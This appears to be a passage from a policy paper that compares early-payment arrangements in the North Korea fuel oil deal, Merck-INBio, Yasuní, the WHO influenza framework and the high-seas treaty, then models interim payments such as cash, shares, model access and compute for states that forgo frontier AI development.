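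It is hard to say how much of this was due to the oil, because North Korea was also waiting for the reactors and better relations with Washington. But it tolerated years of reactor delays while the oil kept coming, and announced the restart within a month of losing the oil. Restarting was easy because the old reactor was still standing and the spent fuel was still in the country. In theory, the ability to restart gives the other side a reason to keep its promises, and here it probably helped keep the oil coming. When KEDO fell behind in 1998, senators from both parties said they were worried about what North Korea might do.

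North Korea received the oil in exchange for a freeze at known sites, so the shipments could not stop work that nobody was monitoring. The agreement deliberately put off for years the inspections that might have revealed more. If KEDO's board believed North Korea was cheating, its only choices were to keep sending oil or to stop and lose the freeze.

The oil also did little to speed up construction of the reactors. KEDO owed another 500,000 tons for every year that the first reactor was late, which gave it a reason to finish sooner, but at 2001 prices a year's oil cost only about $81 million, less than 2% of the cost of the project. The United States paid for nearly all of the oil, while South Korea and Japan were paying for the reactors.

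## Early payments in biodiversity, oil and influenza agreements

The fuel oil kept North Korea in the deal for years while it waited for its reactors. Four other agreements made early payments, or tried to, in return for rainforest samples, flu viruses, access to deep-sea life and leaving oil in the ground. Ecuador's oil offer is the only one in which a state gave something up. The others are more like licences for a future medicine, because the main benefit depends on a product that may never exist.

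### Merck's contract with INBio

In September 1991 the American drug company Merck signed a contract with Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit organisation. Costa Rica is about the size of West Virginia but has about 500,000 species, nearly 5% of the world's total, according to INBio's director, Rodrigo Gámez, in *The Link Between Biodiversity and Sustainable Development*.

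INBio would collect wild plants, insects and microorganisms and send extracts to Merck, which would screen them for possible drugs. In return, according to Utne Reader's *Pharmaceutical Giant Shares the Wealth*, Merck provided a two-year research and sampling budget of $1.14 million, gave technical help and training, and promised royalties on any product. About $135,000 of the budget was laboratory equipment. INBio agreed to pass on 10% of the budget and half of any royalties to Costa Rica's national parks. GRAIN's *Conservationists or corsairs*, a critical account of the deal, notes that Merck also got the exclusive right to evaluate and develop the samples.

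Third World Network describes a model in which companies would pay modest fees at the start and larger royalties once they had patented and sold a product. INBio also hoped for jobs processing natural ingredients.

Whether $1.14 million was a good price depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the samples had a 5% chance of leading to one drug, which would go on sale in year 15 and earn INBio $10 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, and with no risk that Merck would default, that prospect was worth about $1 million in 1991. The early payment could easily have been worth more than the royalties, even though the royalties would have come to $100 million if everything had gone well. (INBio had to spend much of the early money on collecting, so it was not all gain.)

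Merck and INBio renewed the contract on similar terms in 1994, 1996 and 1998, according to Lesser and Krattiger. The collaboration ended in 1999, and Merck never sold a drug made from INBio's samples. INBio therefore received the early payments and training, but no drug royalties from Merck. INBio was short of money by 2015, when it handed its collections over to the Costa Rican state.

The short contracts protected INBio fairly well while they lasted. As long as Merck wanted more samples, INBio could stop sending them if Merck didn't pay. It couldn't enforce the royalties this way, because they would have come due years after Merck had everything it needed.

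Lesser and Krattiger also think countries' high expectations have discouraged companies from making such deals. A country that prices every sample as a possible blockbuster drug may lose a buyer who wants one for an industrial use worth far less. A restraining state could make the same mistake by turning down smaller, earlier benefits to hold out for a dementia cure.

### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

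In 2007 President Rafael Correa told the United Nations General Assembly that Ecuador was willing to leave 846 million barrels of oil, about a fifth of its reserves, under Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. Correa asked other countries for at least $3.6 billion, half the revenue Ecuador would lose, according to a paper published by the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to Amazon Watch, an environmental group, they would pay it over 13 years. That is about $277 million a year.

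Donors would have benefited for as long as the oil stayed in the ground, without waiting for a discovery. National Geographic (2013) reports that the plan would have prevented an estimated 410 million tons of carbon emissions, so donors would have paid a low price, less than $9 a ton, and would also have helped protect a rainforest.

One worry was that Ecuador would take the money and drill later. In August 2010, the government and the United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund to hold the contributions, and Ecuador offered larger donors certificates promising a refund if it ever extracted the oil. These measures partly addressed the worry, but a government desperate enough to drill might also have been too poor to repay donors.

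The fund received very little money. It held $6.5 million at the end of 2012, according to Michigan Public (2013). By the time Correa dissolved the scheme in August 2013, Ecuador had collected $13 million and had another $116 million in pledges, by Amazon Watch's figures. Ecuador Times' *Yasuní initiative will be officially reverted* (2013) gives a much higher total of about $300 million, but also reports that only about $13 million had arrived. The $13 million was less than 0.4% of what Correa had asked for, and the fundraising campaign had cost $7.3 million.

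Correa blamed the donors, saying "We weren't asking for charity" in the televised speech that ended the scheme (PBS, 2013). But drilling had also become more tempting. Ecuador's original request was based on an estimated loss of a little over $7 billion, and by 2013 Correa was saying that the oil could bring in $18 billion to fight poverty. If the two estimates are comparable, the $3.6 billion Ecuador requested would have covered half of the loss by the first estimate but only a fifth by the second. A restraining state that agreed to a fixed yearly sum would face the same problem if frontier AI turned out to be more valuable than it had expected.

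One reason so few countries paid is that everyone benefits from a cooler climate, so each government could leave the bill to the others. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, did not want to pay a country for not doing something, partly because other oil producers might then ask for the same. Another possible reason, based on Harstad's forest model, is that a buyer can put off paying while the trees are still standing. Ecuador's voters may also have made waiting look safe. Amazon Watch cites polls in which 90% of them wanted to leave the oil alone, so a donor could reasonably have hoped that it would stay in the ground without payment.

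That hope was disappointed at first, when Ecuador began pumping oil from the area in 2016. In August 2023, about 59% of voters in a national referendum chose to stop pumping, with no foreign compensation on offer.

### Flu companies pay while they wait for a pandemic

The influenza agreement began with a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia refused to share further samples of bird flu virus. Indonesia felt cheated because a company had used a virus from the country to develop a vaccine that Indonesia could not afford. The virologist Malik Peiris recounts the dispute in *One world, one health*, an interview with infectious disease researchers. The refusal worried health officials worldwide because laboratories need such samples to track dangerous strains and prepare vaccines.

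After four years of negotiation, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries send flu viruses that might cause a pandemic to a network of WHO-affiliated laboratories, and WHO can pass them on to companies. The companies then owe two things:

- **Vaccines later.** A manufacturer that receives a virus signs a supply contract with WHO. It typically agrees to donate at least 10% of its vaccine production during a pandemic, or to reserve that much at affordable prices, according to Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*.
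- **Money now.** Makers of flu vaccines, medicines and tests that use the laboratory network together contribute $28 million a year. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains that each company's share depends on its nature and capacities.

Most of the money goes to countries that are poorly prepared for a pandemic. WHO sets aside a smaller part to spend when a pandemic begins, and uses some to run the scheme and negotiate supply contracts. *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos* lists laboratories, disease surveillance, medicine regulators and pandemic planning among the things the money has paid for.

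The companies have paid $350 million in fifteen years, and 86 countries have received support, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Split evenly, the current $28 million a year would give each of those countries about $330,000 annually. That amount is useful for a laboratory but tiny compared with what a country would lose in a pandemic without vaccines.

WHO describes the influenza contribution as "to be paid by" manufacturers, but a resolution of its member states cannot bind a private company. *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, an analysis sympathetic to industry, calls the payments voluntary and questions whether a few manufacturers are a lasting source of funds. IP-Watch's *WHO influenza preparedness report shows companies not fulfilling obligations* (2014) covered early complaints that some manufacturers were not meeting their commitments.

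The supply contracts, however, are legally binding. WHO has signed more than 100 of them, including 15 with vaccine manufacturers, and says they secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* estimates that this would provide roughly 700 million doses for low- and middle-income countries, or about one for every ten people there.

Nobody knows whether those doses would arrive, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009 to test the contracts. Hampton and colleagues fear that export bans and rich countries' demand for vaccines would stop the deliveries, and that WHO has too little bargaining power to object. The industry-friendly analysis also questions whether manufacturers could export the doses during a pandemic. A contract binds the manufacturer, but the government of the country where the factory is located can still block exports.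 A restraining state with a licence from a foreign company would face the same risk unless it could make the medicine at home.

The countries that supply viruses may also be losing leverage over companies. A company has to sign a supply contract when it receives a physical sample, but the framework's definition of biological materials leaves out genetic sequence data, according to *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on sharing pathogens. Some vaccine makers can now work from a published sequence, and those that never need a sample may never have to sign a contract.

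Governments nevertheless used the framework as the model for Article 12 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in 2025 and which also covers other diseases.

### A yearly payment for life on the high seas

The waters and seabed outside any country's jurisdiction make up nearly two-thirds of the world's ocean. Sponges and microbes there carry genes that could one day lead to a medicine, a cosmetic or a way to clean up pollution. Poorer countries, which have few research ships, would not accept a treaty on the high seas unless it required states to share the money from such discoveries. Governments adopted the treaty in June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026.

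Harvard University's *Monetary benefit sharing* describes two stages of payment under Article 14. Every party owes an *assessed contribution*, its share of the agreement's running costs. In the first stage, each developed party also pays half that amount each year into a special fund that helps developing parties carry out the agreement. The second stage begins when the conference of the parties adopts rules for sharing commercial proceeds. These could include payments when a product reaches a milestone, a percentage of sales, or a regular fee based on how much a party uses the genetic material. A party may delay applying the new rules for up to four years, but it must keep making the first-stage payment until it applies them.

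This agreement is the only one of the four that requires states to pay whether or not anyone discovers anything. The requirement is appropriate because Harvard University expects commercial proceeds to be rare and decades away.

The weakness is the size of the payment, which depends on the cost of the secretariat and meetings. Suppose these running costs were $10 million a year and developed parties covered 80% of them. The special fund would then get $4 million a year from all developed parties combined, a seventh of what the flu companies pay. Because the payment is tied to running costs, it would fall if the secretariat became cheaper and would not rise after a valuable discovery.

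As of early December 2026, the first conference of the parties has not met. It will run from 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York. Until it adopts a budget, nobody can calculate half of a party's share. A preparatory commission finished its work in April 2026 with parts of the financial rules still in dispute, including how to treat parties that fall behind on payments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). The commission's draft would cap each party's share of the running costs at 22%.

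The special fund isn't ready either. The commission recommended that the first conference appoint a committee of 35 to write the fund's founding document, which the second conference would then adopt. UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) expects this to take at least another two years. The committee has to decide who governs the fund, who can draw on it and on what terms.

Critics object that the agreement promises sharing but doesn't set the terms. The Commonwealth Secretariat (2026) notes that the parties have yet to determine how to share the proceeds. IISD's *Financing our ocean commons* calls the financial provisions "largely aspirational" until the parties put them into operation. The criticism is fair, although governments might never have signed a treaty that set the percentages. They did at least agree on what developed parties owe in the meantime.

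The voting rules could keep the first stage going for a long time. If the parties can't reach consensus on how to share proceeds, they need a three-quarters majority. With 104 parties in October 2026 (Institute for Security Studies, *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP*, 2026), 27 could block the rules if everyone voted. Rich parties may be content to keep paying a small, predictable sum. Poorer parties also have a reason to be careful, because the new rules would end those payments. If the rules offered only a percentage of sales instead, developing countries might receive nothing for decades. A regular fee would avoid this.

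### Who had to pay, and until when

| Agreement | Early money | Was payment compulsory? | Who loses if the main benefit never comes? | What ends the payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck and INBio | $1.14 million for the first two years | Yes, under each short contract | Merck loses its search costs, INBio its royalties | The last contract ended in 1999 |
| Yasuní | $13 million of the $3.6 billion requested | No | No discovery needed; Ecuador risked not being paid | Ecuador dissolved the scheme in 2013 |
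| Influenza framework | $28 million a year | Doubtful for the money; yes for the vaccines | Countries without their own vaccine makers | Nothing yet |
| High-seas agreement | Half of each developed party's assessed contribution | Yes, for developed parties | Developed parties at first; later it depends on the rules | New rules on sharing proceeds |

Voluntary payment has a poor record outside Ecuador too. The Cali Fund, set up under the Convention on Biological Diversity, asks for contributions from companies that use genetic data from nature. The Institute for Security Studies reports that the fund has received $6,000 from two companies since February 2025.

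The flu companies are the exception, since they have paid hundreds of millions of dollars although nobody could easily have forced them to. They are few enough for WHO to write to each one every year, and they continually use its laboratory network. Merck similarly kept paying because it wanted the next batch of samples. Ecuador's donors, by contrast, were scattered and would have benefited from the forest whether or not they paid. A legal duty probably helps, but whether the payer still needs something from the recipient seems to matter at least as much, as the theory of commitment problems would also predict.

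A compulsory payment can still be hard to collect. The high-seas agreement doesn't define a "developed" party, so a state could argue that it owes nothing, and the parties haven't agreed how strictly to treat those that fall behind on payments.

INBio's contract with Merck divided the risk of failure most clearly. Merck paid for the search whether or not it found a drug, so if the search failed, INBio lost only the royalties it might have earned. The influenza framework protects poorer countries much less. Companies' yearly contributions improve those countries' laboratories, but they fall far short of making up for the promised vaccines if a closed border blocks delivery.

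Developed parties to the high-seas agreement can stop their yearly payments once rules for sharing proceeds apply to them, even if there are no proceeds yet to share. Under the Geneva agreement, by contrast, North Korea would have received oil until the first reactor was finished.

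## Interim payments for states that forgo frontier AI

While a restraining state waits twelve years for a medicine, it could receive money, shares in AI companies, access to advanced models, computing power or security guarantees. Researchers have proposed all five, but for other purposes. No published AI proposal appears to contain a full schedule of amounts, dates and penalties for late delivery. In the earlier invented example, a restraining state that loses $30 million a year would need about $34 million a year while it waits.

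### What a developer state could give

Cash is the simplest payment. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients may value it more than goods of the same price, because they can spend it on anything. Companies could hand over part of their profits, or governments could tax AI companies and pass the money on. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. The proposal is meant to narrow the technology gap between rich and poor countries, so a state would not have to give up frontier AI to qualify. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) does combine sharing money and technology with stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it focuses mainly on fair access for countries that AI development currently leaves out.

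Some of this money would come too late to help states during the wait. Under the *Windfall Clause*, a 2019 proposal that Dennis and colleagues describe, AI companies promise to donate part of their profits once these pass a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Companies may be willing to sign early because they owe nothing until then, but this also means that a restraining state would receive nothing from the clause in year 3.

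Shares could pay sooner and, unlike the fixed sum that Ecuador requested for leaving its oil in the ground, should rise in value if frontier AI turns out to be worth more than expected. Dennis and colleagues describe an *AI Growth Bond*, under which a public body would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) would let foreign governments, including rivals, buy shares in the companies building AGI, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shares with extra votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom thinks ownership might make rivals less eager to race, and that property law may hold up better than a purpose-built institution.

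But a state that buys shares at the market price is making an investment, and receives no compensation for forgoing frontier AI. To turn Bostrom's idea into an interim payment, the developer state would have to buy the shares and give them to the forgoing state. It should hand them over in yearly batches, since a state that got them all at the start could keep them and resume frontier development.

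#### The most specific offer so far

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to a worked-out deal. It sketches a joint project of the United States and eight allies, modelled on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Other countries would be "in good standing" if they verifiably trained no frontier models without the project's permission and did not attack its members. They would share 10% of the project's equity, half of it split equally between countries and half by population. They could also trade in AI products and buy cheap, restricted access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all these benefits.

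The aim is to discourage racing and model theft, and there are no yearly payments or dates. The equity would also match the losses poorly. In a hypothetical case, 150 countries with a combined population of seven billion are in good standing, and the project pays out $100 billion a year.

- Barbados would get just over $33 million, for giving up almost nothing.
- A country of 50 million people would get about $69 million, whether or not it could have built frontier AI.
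- China would get about $1 billion, a fortieth of what a single one-gigawatt data centre campus costs.

The equal split is a reasonable way to share wealth, but it would do little to persuade states to forgo frontier AI. It also wouldn't pay them anything until the project made a profit.

#### Models, computing power and protection

A developer state could give the restraining state access to its best models on the first day. If it ran the models on its own computers and let the restraining state send requests, it could block dangerous uses, but it could also cut off the service. Dennis and colleagues worry that a developer state could use that power to force other concessions.

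*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the leading state could put its model on secured hardware held by the recipient state. The recipient could then use the model privately, and nobody could take it back. This would remove the threat of a cut-off, but a recipient that broke the agreement would also keep the model. Models become outdated quickly, though, so the leading state could make each new version conditional on continued restraint. Dennis and colleagues caution that hardware controls of this kind still need substantial research.

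Computing power is the most common incentive in the drafts that would stop or restrict training. Belfield would offer access to chips. MIRI, the institute behind Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Both proposals aim to persuade more states to join, and neither links the computing power to the wait for discoveries.

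Handing over the chips themselves would be risky, because a single year's payment of $34 million could buy enough of them to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000, so $34 million would buy roughly 1,100. They estimate that 16 of these chips need around a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so 1,100 could reach the limit they set on training, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about ten days. Remote access to a supervised data centre is safer, because the provider can check what kind of work the chips are doing.

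Security guarantees address the loss of military power, which money can't easily replace. Forethought's promise to respect sovereignty is one example. Scher and colleagues also propose guarantees but do not say what form they would take. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence. A state could use it immediately, and it might also protect the giver, since attacks spread across borders. Ukraine's experience suggests that a tool that works now is worth more than a promise of help in a crisis.

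| Form | Proposed by | Their main purpose | When it starts to help | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Dennis and colleagues; *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* | Development, fairer shares, cooperation | At once, unless it depends on profits | Future payments only |
| Shares | Bostrom; Forethought | Wide ownership, less racing | When dividends begin, or on sale | Hard once the recipient owns them |
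| Access to models | Dennis and colleagues; Forethought | Development, safety cooperation | At once | Yes, unless the recipient holds a copy |
| Computing power | Belfield; MIRI; Scher and colleagues | Wider membership | At once for remote access | Yes, if remote |
| Security guarantees | Forethought; Scher and colleagues | Reassurance, wider membership | At once for defensive tools | Promises yes, tools partly |

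The recipient would have had some of these benefits anyway. Most countries can already buy access to leading models or download slightly weaker ones. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease them as a favour. As with a licence, a state that forgoes frontier AI should count only what the agreement adds. Permission to keep buying chips, for example, is worth little to a state that could already buy them.

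### How large the payment has to be

Let the developer state pay *a* each year from signing until the medicine arrives in year *T*. The restraining state discounts at *r* and allows for a lapse risk of *h*. If *C* is the present value of its losses from restraint and *V* the present value of the licence, the smallest payment it should accept satisfies

*a* × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*r*+*h*)*T*</sup>) / (*r* + *h*) + *V* = *C*.

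The fraction is the present value of a promise to pay $1 a year until the medicine arrives. The payments and the licence together have to match the losses.

In the invented example, the licence is worth $71 million today, given a discount rate of 8%, a lapse risk of 3% and a twelve-year wait. Suppose restraint costs the state $30 million a year for 20 years.

1. At 8%, those losses have a present value of about $299 million.
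2. The licence covers $71 million, which leaves $228 million.
3. At 11% (the discount rate plus the lapse risk), $1 a year for twelve years is worth $6.66 today.
4. Dividing $228 million by 6.66 gives about $34 million a year.

The payment is higher than the yearly loss, even though the licence already covers almost a quarter of the total, mainly because the losses go on for 20 years and the payments for only 12. That difference alone would bring the payment to just under $30 million. The rest, nearly $5 million a year, makes up for the chance that the payments stop early.

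The interim payment therefore supplies three-quarters of the compensation, and the medicine supplies the rest. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Payment per year |
|---|---|
| The example as above | $34 million |
| No licence, only money | $45 million |
| No lapse risk | $24 million |
| Lapse risk of 10% | $56 million |
| Discount rate of 3% instead of 8% | $35 million |
| The state can resume at once, without lasting loss, if the promise lapses | $26 million |
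| Medicine and default date both five years sooner | $36 million, for seven years |
| Yearly loss starts at $30 million and grows by 5% a year | $57 million |

The discount rate hardly affects the size of the payment in this example, although it greatly affected the value of the licence on its own. A lower rate increases the present value of both the distant medicine and the state's later losses, and the two effects nearly cancel. Negotiators could probably agree on a payment without settling whether the rate should be 3% or 8%.

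Reliability deserves much more attention. A developer state whose promise was beyond doubt would save $10 million a year compared with one that had a 3% risk of lapsing. The right to resume frontier AI development is nearly as valuable, because a state will accept smaller payments if it can leave the agreement when they stop.

Faster drug development raises the yearly payment slightly because there are fewer years in which to pay it, but the total falls from $411 million to about $250 million.

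The last row may be the most realistic. Finke assumes that states signing an agreement to limit frontier AI would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time. If so, the loss from restraint would probably grow too, and a constant $30 million would be too low.

Reducing the loss can be cheaper than compensating for it. Cutting the yearly loss by $1 million lowers the required payment by about $1.5 million, because the loss lasts longer than the payments. A security guarantee or a reliable supply of models is worth offering if it reduces the loss at a reasonable cost.

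All these figures are the least the restraining state should accept. The most the developer state would pay falls as the restraining state loses its ability to return to frontier AI. Under the rule derived earlier for self-enforcing payments, and treating the $34 million as permanent, the developer state would need to gain at least $64 million a year from the restraint if the other state could return in five years, and about $310 million a year if returning took 20 years.

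### When the medicine is late

Drug trials often run late, so the two states have to decide who pays for a delay. Suppose the medicine in the example is delayed from year 12 to year 17, while the date when it would have arrived anyway stays at year 20. The licence would then have been worth only $20 million at signing, instead of $71 million.

If the payments run for a *fixed period* of twelve years, the restraining state bears the whole $51 million difference. The developer state owes nothing after year 12, so it has little reason to hurry and may let a difficult programme fall behind schedule.

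If the payments continue until the medicine arrives, the restraining state gets $34 million a year for another five years. Those extra payments have a present value of $35 million at signing, which covers about two-thirds of the difference. To cover all of it, the payment would have to rise to $50 million a year during the delay, which is the expected value of a 50% chance at a medicine worth $100 million a year. If trials have already shown that the medicine works and only the factory is late, the state is losing the full $100 million a year and should ask for that amount.

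An increase in the payments also gives the developer state an incentive to finish sooner. This incentive is weak if the government pays the penalty while a private company runs the trials, much as the United States bought North Korea's oil while South Korea and Japan paid for the reactors. To strengthen it, the government would have to pass the penalty on to the company, which would then want a higher price for taking part.

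If payments continue until a medicine arrives, the restraining state too has a reason to delay it, because its own regulator and health service help decide when it arrives. The state would gain nothing by delaying a medicine worth $100 million a year to keep a payment of $34 million, but it might slow the paperwork for one worth $20 million a year. The agreement could avoid this by ending the payments a set time after the developer state has supplied the licence, the trial data and the first doses, whether or not the restraining state has used them.

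#### If the medicine never comes

With fixed payments of $34 million, the restraining state comes out $71 million ahead in present value if the medicine works and $71 million behind if it fails. The two states could share this risk by stopping the payments in year 12 if the medicine arrives but continuing them to year 20 if it fails. The fair payment would then be $31 million, and the restraining state would end up only $49 million ahead or behind.

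A government relying on one potential dementia treatment would probably prefer interim payments that continue until the treatment works. A developer state with licences in many countries could bear the risk of a drug failing more easily, since some of its medicines would succeed. The developer state would be tempted to present a weak drug as a success to stop paying, so an independent regulator should decide whether the drug works.

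#### If a state breaks the agreement

*Repayment after a breach* protects the payer. If the restraining state secretly resumed frontier development in year 11, full repayment would cost it about $377 million. But money that a government has already spent is hard to collect. Shares held by a custodian are easier to recover than cash, and stopping the next payment is easier still. Forethought's plan takes this last approach. A country that breaks the rules loses its benefits but doesn't have to repay anything.

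A repayment clause also gives the developer state a reason to allege a breach, especially just before it owes something expensive. Forethought would require two-thirds of the equity and two-thirds of the founders to agree on whether a country is in good standing. But the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%, so together they could remove a country's standing without any outsider's support. A state forgoing frontier AI would want someone other than the founders to judge the facts.

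The clause should not apply if the developer state stopped paying first. Otherwise it would punish the restraining state for carrying out the threat that keeps the payments coming. The draft by Scher and colleagues is harsher, requiring any state that leaves to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. That suits a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but a state that can leave only by losing its large chip clusters has little leverage over a partner that owes it money.

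#### Restraint that tightens

The developer state could also ask for less at first. Suppose the restraining state accepts modest limits that cost it $10 million a year, and stops completely only when the medicine arrives. The present value of its losses falls to $145 million, and the yearly payment to $11 million. Any delay in the medicine also delays the full stop, so the developer state bears most of the risk.

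This arrangement is by far the cheapest in the example, but it secures the least restraint in the early years, when restraint might matter most. AI could change a great deal in twelve years. The restraining state would be tempted to build as much as the limits allow in that time, and the developer state would be tempted to deliver something minor and call it the promised benefit. Tightening the limits in small steps, each tied to a particular delivery, would limit both problems.

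| Term | Who bears the cost of delay | What the restraining state is tempted to do | What the developer state is tempted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Restraining state | Resume when the money ends | Let the programme drift |
| Payment until arrival | Shared | Slow the approval of a weak medicine | Declare arrival early |
| Increases during delay | Developer state | Slow approval, more strongly | Rush the trials |
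| Repayment after a breach | Depends on the other terms | Hide a breach | Allege a breach |
| Restraint that tightens | Mostly the developer state | Build up to each limit | Deliver something minor |

A sensible combination would be to pay states until the AI-enabled medicines and technologies arrive, increase the payments during any delay, and set a final date after which both sides renegotiate. This would cost more than paying for a fixed period, but it would give the payer some control over its risk.

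### Objections to paying

Even with a licence, cash makes up about three-quarters of the compensation. A government could instead take $45 million a year entirely in cash and buy whatever medicines it wanted, so there is little reason to include a licence for medicines that will be on open sale at a fair price. A licence is useful when the patent owner won't sell, or when supplies are short and rich countries are served first, because cash alone doesn't guarantee access. Including one saves the developer state about $11 million a year, so the state should offer it only if the patent owner's lost sales and the cost of supply total less than that. These costs will often be below that amount for a medicine that the owner would have sold little of in the recipient country anyway.

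A more serious worry is that giving other states access to models and computing power could spread powerful AI. Dennis and colleagues note that some forms of sharing are practically impossible to reverse. Sharing could also bring a lagging state close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race. A developer state can limit the danger by offering narrow tools, for medicine or farming, or by supervising access to general ones. But closer supervision reveals more about what the other state's ministries are doing, which makes the access less valuable to them. Where the two states distrust each other, cash or shares are probably better, though inspections would still be needed because a government can spend cash on chips.

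A state that has been paid once might resort to blackmail, demanding more every year. It can try this while it keeps the means to resume its programme, but once the programme has decayed, the developer state is more likely to reopen the terms. A demand for more can also be fair if the loss from restraint is growing. In the example where the loss grows by 5% a year, the states could agree in advance on a payment that starts at $44 million and grows at the same rate, reaching about $81 million in year 12. Payment in shares would adjust without a formula. To discourage states from starting a programme in order to sell it, the agreement could base eligibility on what each state had built by a date before the talks began, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty used a cutoff date to define nuclear-weapon states.

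Donors might stop paying, and their record on aid is poor. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for all developing countries, which would cover about three years of payments to the single state in the example. A state that has built its budget around the payments could end up more vulnerable than if it had never been promised them. Placing money in escrow or transferring shares in advance reduces this risk. Payments for restraint also have an advantage over aid, because the payer gets something it wants each year, but a parliament may not see the benefit of paying a foreign government not to run an AI programme. A state that forgoes frontier AI should therefore include the risk of a lapse in its price, which is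 already $56 million a year if that risk is 10%.

Even if markets spread the benefits of AI, a state that stopped developing frontier AI would still need to be paid unless markets also made up for what it lost, such as its military weight and its chance of leading. Some people would object that no payment is needed because markets will spread the benefits anyway. Dennis and colleagues give this view some support, noting that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model. If markets would deliver the medicine just as soon without an agreement, the licence is worth nothing, and the required payment rises from $34 million to $45 million. This is a good reason not to pay in licences, or in access to models that anyone can buy.
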